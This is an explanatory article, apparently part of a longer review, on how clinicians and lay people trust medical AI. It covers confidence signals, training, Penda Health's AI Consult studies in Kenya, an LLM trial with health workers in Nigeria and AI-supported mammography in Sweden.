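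**Showing uncertainty.** The people who saw the bare answer also saw how confident the AI was, and lay people in that group still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong. Every answer came with a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether the figure helped. It could help if the AI is less sure when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 10 of 12 cases and marks four as uncertain, and a lay user is right 70% of the time alone. If both of the AI's errors are among the four uncertain cases, a user who copies the other eight answers and judges the four herself will get 8 + 4 × 0.7 = 10.8 right on average, compared with 10 if she copied everything. If the AI is no less sure when it is wrong, the same approach gets her only about 9.5 on average, so she would do better to copy every answer.

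A confidence figure is therefore useful only if the AI tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Written reasons can hide how unsure it is. GPT-4V, for example, was instructed to list only the criteria it was certain of. Xu argues in Columbia DBMI's article that a health AI should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely heavily on its answer.

**Training.** Lay participants first studied a guide to recognising melanoma by asymmetry, irregular borders, multiple colours and size, and answered practice questions with feedback. They still followed many wrong answers. The guide may have made GPT-4V's written reasons more persuasive, because they used the same criteria. Everyone received the same training, which covered melanoma and not how AI fails, so the result doesn't show whether teaching people about AI errors would work better.

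Some people may be more inclined to check. The doctors and students also answered three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days, and they had to say when it covered half the loaf (day 39). People who solved more of the puzzles were less likely to be deferential. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people to solve such puzzles would make them better at spotting an AI's mistakes.

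**Feedback on past errors.** Users who learned which of the AI's answers were wrong could adjust their trust, but they would need many cases. An AI that is right 70% of the time will get at least 10 of 12 cases right about a quarter of the time, so a dozen cases can't reliably distinguish it from the AI in the skin experiment. Feedback can also lower trust too far, as when people in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments abandoned a model that forecast better than they did. The radiologists using a blood-clot detector came to accept more of its findings with experience, but this was not necessarily an improvement.

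The most useful feedback would probably describe the kinds of case an AI gets wrong, since an overall score doesn't help with the next patient. In the skin experiment, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were unusual or the photograph contained something unexpected. A doctor who knew this could follow the AI on a faint rash and rely on her own judgment for an unusual one. The researchers found the pattern by looking at examples after the experiment, so someone would still have to teach it to a new group of doctors and test whether they made fewer mistakes.

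## When clinicians like a tool, does care improve?

In most of the experiments so far, doctors, students and lay people judged photographs, exam questions or simulated patients, and no real treatment depended on their answers. In a working clinic, staff rate a tool after using it on real patients, so their ratings can be compared with how those patients fared. AI Consult is one of the few AI health tools with user ratings, expert reviews of the records and data on patient outcomes. It is an LLM that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship but is not a doctor.

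### The button everyone liked

In the first version of the tool, launched in February 2024, a clinical officer pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback, and got a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers its first eight months, when use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Staff rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. In interviews, they called the tool easy to use, but some consulted it only when a case seemed difficult, so it couldn't catch their mistakes in cases that seemed easy.

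For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when staff were giving those ratings. They found harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 cases it ended up in the final notes. Good advice fully removed a risk from the clinician's notes in 118 cases. The clinician changed nothing in 62% of visits.

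Staff used the tool about 1.35 times per visit, so if each of the 115 visits contained one harmful reply, about 58 replies in 1,000 were harmful. Only 5 ratings in 1,000 were a thumbs down. If the rated replies were typical, staff marked down fewer than one in ten of the harmful ones. They may have left poor replies unrated, but the 67 cases suggest they often didn't recognise them.

### Red, yellow and green

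In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically, described by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When a clinical officer fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines) and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to the LLM GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

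- Green appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore.
- Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, although she can then leave her decision as it was.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early on, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts too often, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

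Good design alone did little to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the software's last check was still red, and also ran the software hidden in the records of colleagues without the tool. After a month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others. It also told each clinician their own rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. The share left in red fell to 20%, compared with 40% among colleagues without the tool. Because the drop followed this push from managers, it is weak evidence that clinicians trusted the alerts.

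The colours did track treatment errors. Independent physicians found errors in 68% of the visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. A clinician who assumed that green meant no treatment error would still have been wrong about a third of the time by the physicians' standard.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

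Korom and colleagues also report how many visits it took to avert one error, which was 13.9 for treatment. The error rate therefore fell by 1 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 7.2 percentage points, and if that was a 12.7% reduction, the rate without the tool was 7.2 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 57%. The same calculation gives the other rates:

| Error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
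| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Half of all visits still contained a treatment error by the panel's standard. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Such disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller instead of creating one, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

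A more serious worry is that the physicians saw only the notes. Suppose a clinical officer always asks about allergies but rarely writes the answer down. If the tool prompts her to record it, her score improves even though her patient's care hasn't changed. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool, compared with 490 without it. The largest gain was in history and examination, where writing more raises scores most.

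Clinicians rated the tool highly in an anonymous survey, which 36 of the 57 who had it (63%) answered. All 36 said that it improved the quality of their care, and 27 (75%) called the effect substantial. If none of the 21 who didn't answer agreed, the share calling it substantial would still be 47% of everyone with the tool. The comments were more mixed than the scores, and one clinician wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead."

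OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physician panel. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so all but one worked for an organisation that stood to gain from a good result.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

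Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. A tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescribing could therefore lead more patients to seek a second opinion.

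### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of the same version began at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two members of the research team held stock options in Penda.

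The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and experienced family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures.

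| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Median patient satisfaction | 4.0 | 4.0 |

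None of these differences was statistically significant. Patients were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had the tool, so it didn't make the visit worse. Their satisfaction doesn't reflect their opinion of the AI, because they couldn't see the tool and didn't know whether their clinician had it.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. Some clinics may have more failures whoever is on duty, and the adjustment tries to remove the effect of such differences. The plausible range for the adjusted effect ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair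 of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a "23% decrease in treatment failures". It adds that the decrease wasn't significant, but a reader would be unlikely to realise that the raw failure rate was higher with the tool.

The results looked better when six family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. These ratings fit the clinicians' own view in the 2025 survey, but fit less well with the decisions on antibiotics and blood pressure, which were no better with the tool. The fever group was small, but the blood pressure comparison included more than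 5,000 adults.

### Why better notes didn't mean fewer failures

Some of the good advice went unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officers' choices were unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, before the coaching and rankings started.

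The officers without the tool may also have performed better than usual. The trial began so soon after the 2025 study, in the same network, that many of them had probably been using AI Consult a week earlier. Korom and colleagues found that users learned from the alerts, since the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If that learning lasted, many of the officers without the tool would still have been benefiting from their earlier use of it.

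Even a successful tool would have had few failures to prevent. In the 2025 study the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, while in the trial only 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most primary care patients have illnesses that pass, and many get better in spite of an error. Suppose that an error doubles a patient's risk of failure. If 57% of visits contain one and the overall failure rate is 2%, the risk without an error is:

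2% ÷ (0.43 + 0.57 × 2) ≈ 1.27%

If the tool cuts treatment errors to 49% of visits, the failure rate becomes 1.27% × (0.51 + 0.49 × 2) ≈ 1.9%. Averting a treatment error in one visit out of 14 would therefore prevent about one failure per 1,000 visits, or four or five in a group of the trial's size.

Chance would obscure such an effect. With 94 failures expected in each group, the two groups would typically differ by about √(94 + 94) ≈ 14 failures by chance alone, and by more when patients of the same clinician have similar results. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

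Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. NPR reported the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, she listened to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have recovered from the cold and been counted as a success on day 14. Njeri says the advice helps about half the time and is seldom wrong. Cases like this may explain why clinicians value a tool whose benefit a trial can't detect, but clinicians also remember such alerts far better than the hundreds that changed nothing.

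Clinicians' ratings of AI Consult agree with the reviews of their notes. The trial makes a large short-term benefit to patients unlikely but leaves open whether there is a small one. Most AI users in Doximity's survey of American physicians also said AI improved patient care and outcomes, but none of them could base that judgment on a trial of this size.

### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

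*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how well care can be judged from notes. It took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a plan, read an LLM's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both plans without knowing which was which, so the ratings did not rely on notes alone. The workers' plans never affected treatment, so the study could not measure their effect on patient outcomes.

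The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the LLM's comments. How much the changes helped depended on who was judging:

| Judge | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own 642 visits | LLM helped them give better care in 95% |
| Academic doctors | Notes on 59 patients | Plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |
| On-site physicians | The same 59 patients, in person | Fell from 93% to 90%, which could be chance |
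| On-site physicians | 450 patients, in person | Fell from 64% to 63%, which could be chance |

The research team chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans, so the error rates in the middle rows aren't typical. But both sets of doctors rated the same plans, and only those who worked from paper saw a clear improvement.

The LLM led workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative (from 52% of patients to 48%), but more negative tests for urinary infection (7% to 11%) and anaemia (8% to 13%). It didn't help them find significantly more of the patients with any of these conditions.

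The on-site physicians also missed nearly all of the anaemia cases, so they weren't perfect judges. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors saw more value in the extra treatment that the LLM suggested. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have had a better idea of which patients would keep taking the pills. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about AI Consult's ratings, because every expert who rated its effect on diagnosis and treatment plans worked from the notes.

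The health workers were poor at judging which of the LLM's recommendations to follow. They followed about a third, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They reported an error by the LLM in 0.5% of visits, yet in the survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that it had made errors. Reports during visits may have been rare because each one required a written explanation. In the same survey, 17 of 19 said that they trusted the LLM's advice, so the users' ratings clearly differed from the measured results, at least for diagnosis and treatment.

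### Breast screening in Sweden

AI-supported mammography has much stronger results. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious spots for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results for nearly 106,000 women:

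| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity was significant and came without extra false alarms, which were the main complaint of radiologists who used the brain-bleed detector. The difference in cancers found between screenings (interval cancers) wasn't significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out at roughly 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, so even a trial of this size has few events to compare. The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

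ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports a 44% cut in readings by radiologists in the trial's interim results. If every mammogram previously got two readings, the average fell to 1.12, so roughly nine in ten women in the AI group had one radiologist read their mammogram instead of two.

Opinions of AI in screening come from other studies and mostly concern AI in general, so they can be compared only loosely with the trial. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 64.7% of radiologists supported AI as a companion reader, but only 29.4% thought it performed as well as a human radiologist. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review, notes that some Swedish radiologists also preferred AI as a complementary reader rather than an independent one. The trial supports their preference for combining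 AI with a radiologist. It can't show whether they underrate the software, because a radiologist read every mammogram and nobody tested the AI alone.

Women's views of AI in breast screening vary by country. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* found that Swedish women strongly supported AI reading and had the most trust in a doctor working with AI, and the trial's results support their view. But *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most women of screening age there wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI. If the Swedish trial results held in Serbia, radiologists working without AI would miss about seven more of every 100 cancers than those working with it.

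The Serbian study also describes a British survey in which women were least keen on using AI for triage, the use that cut the Swedish programme's workload. The British women may have pictured software clearing mammograms that no radiologist would see. In Sweden, triage only determined whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, and a survey that explained this might have got a different answer.
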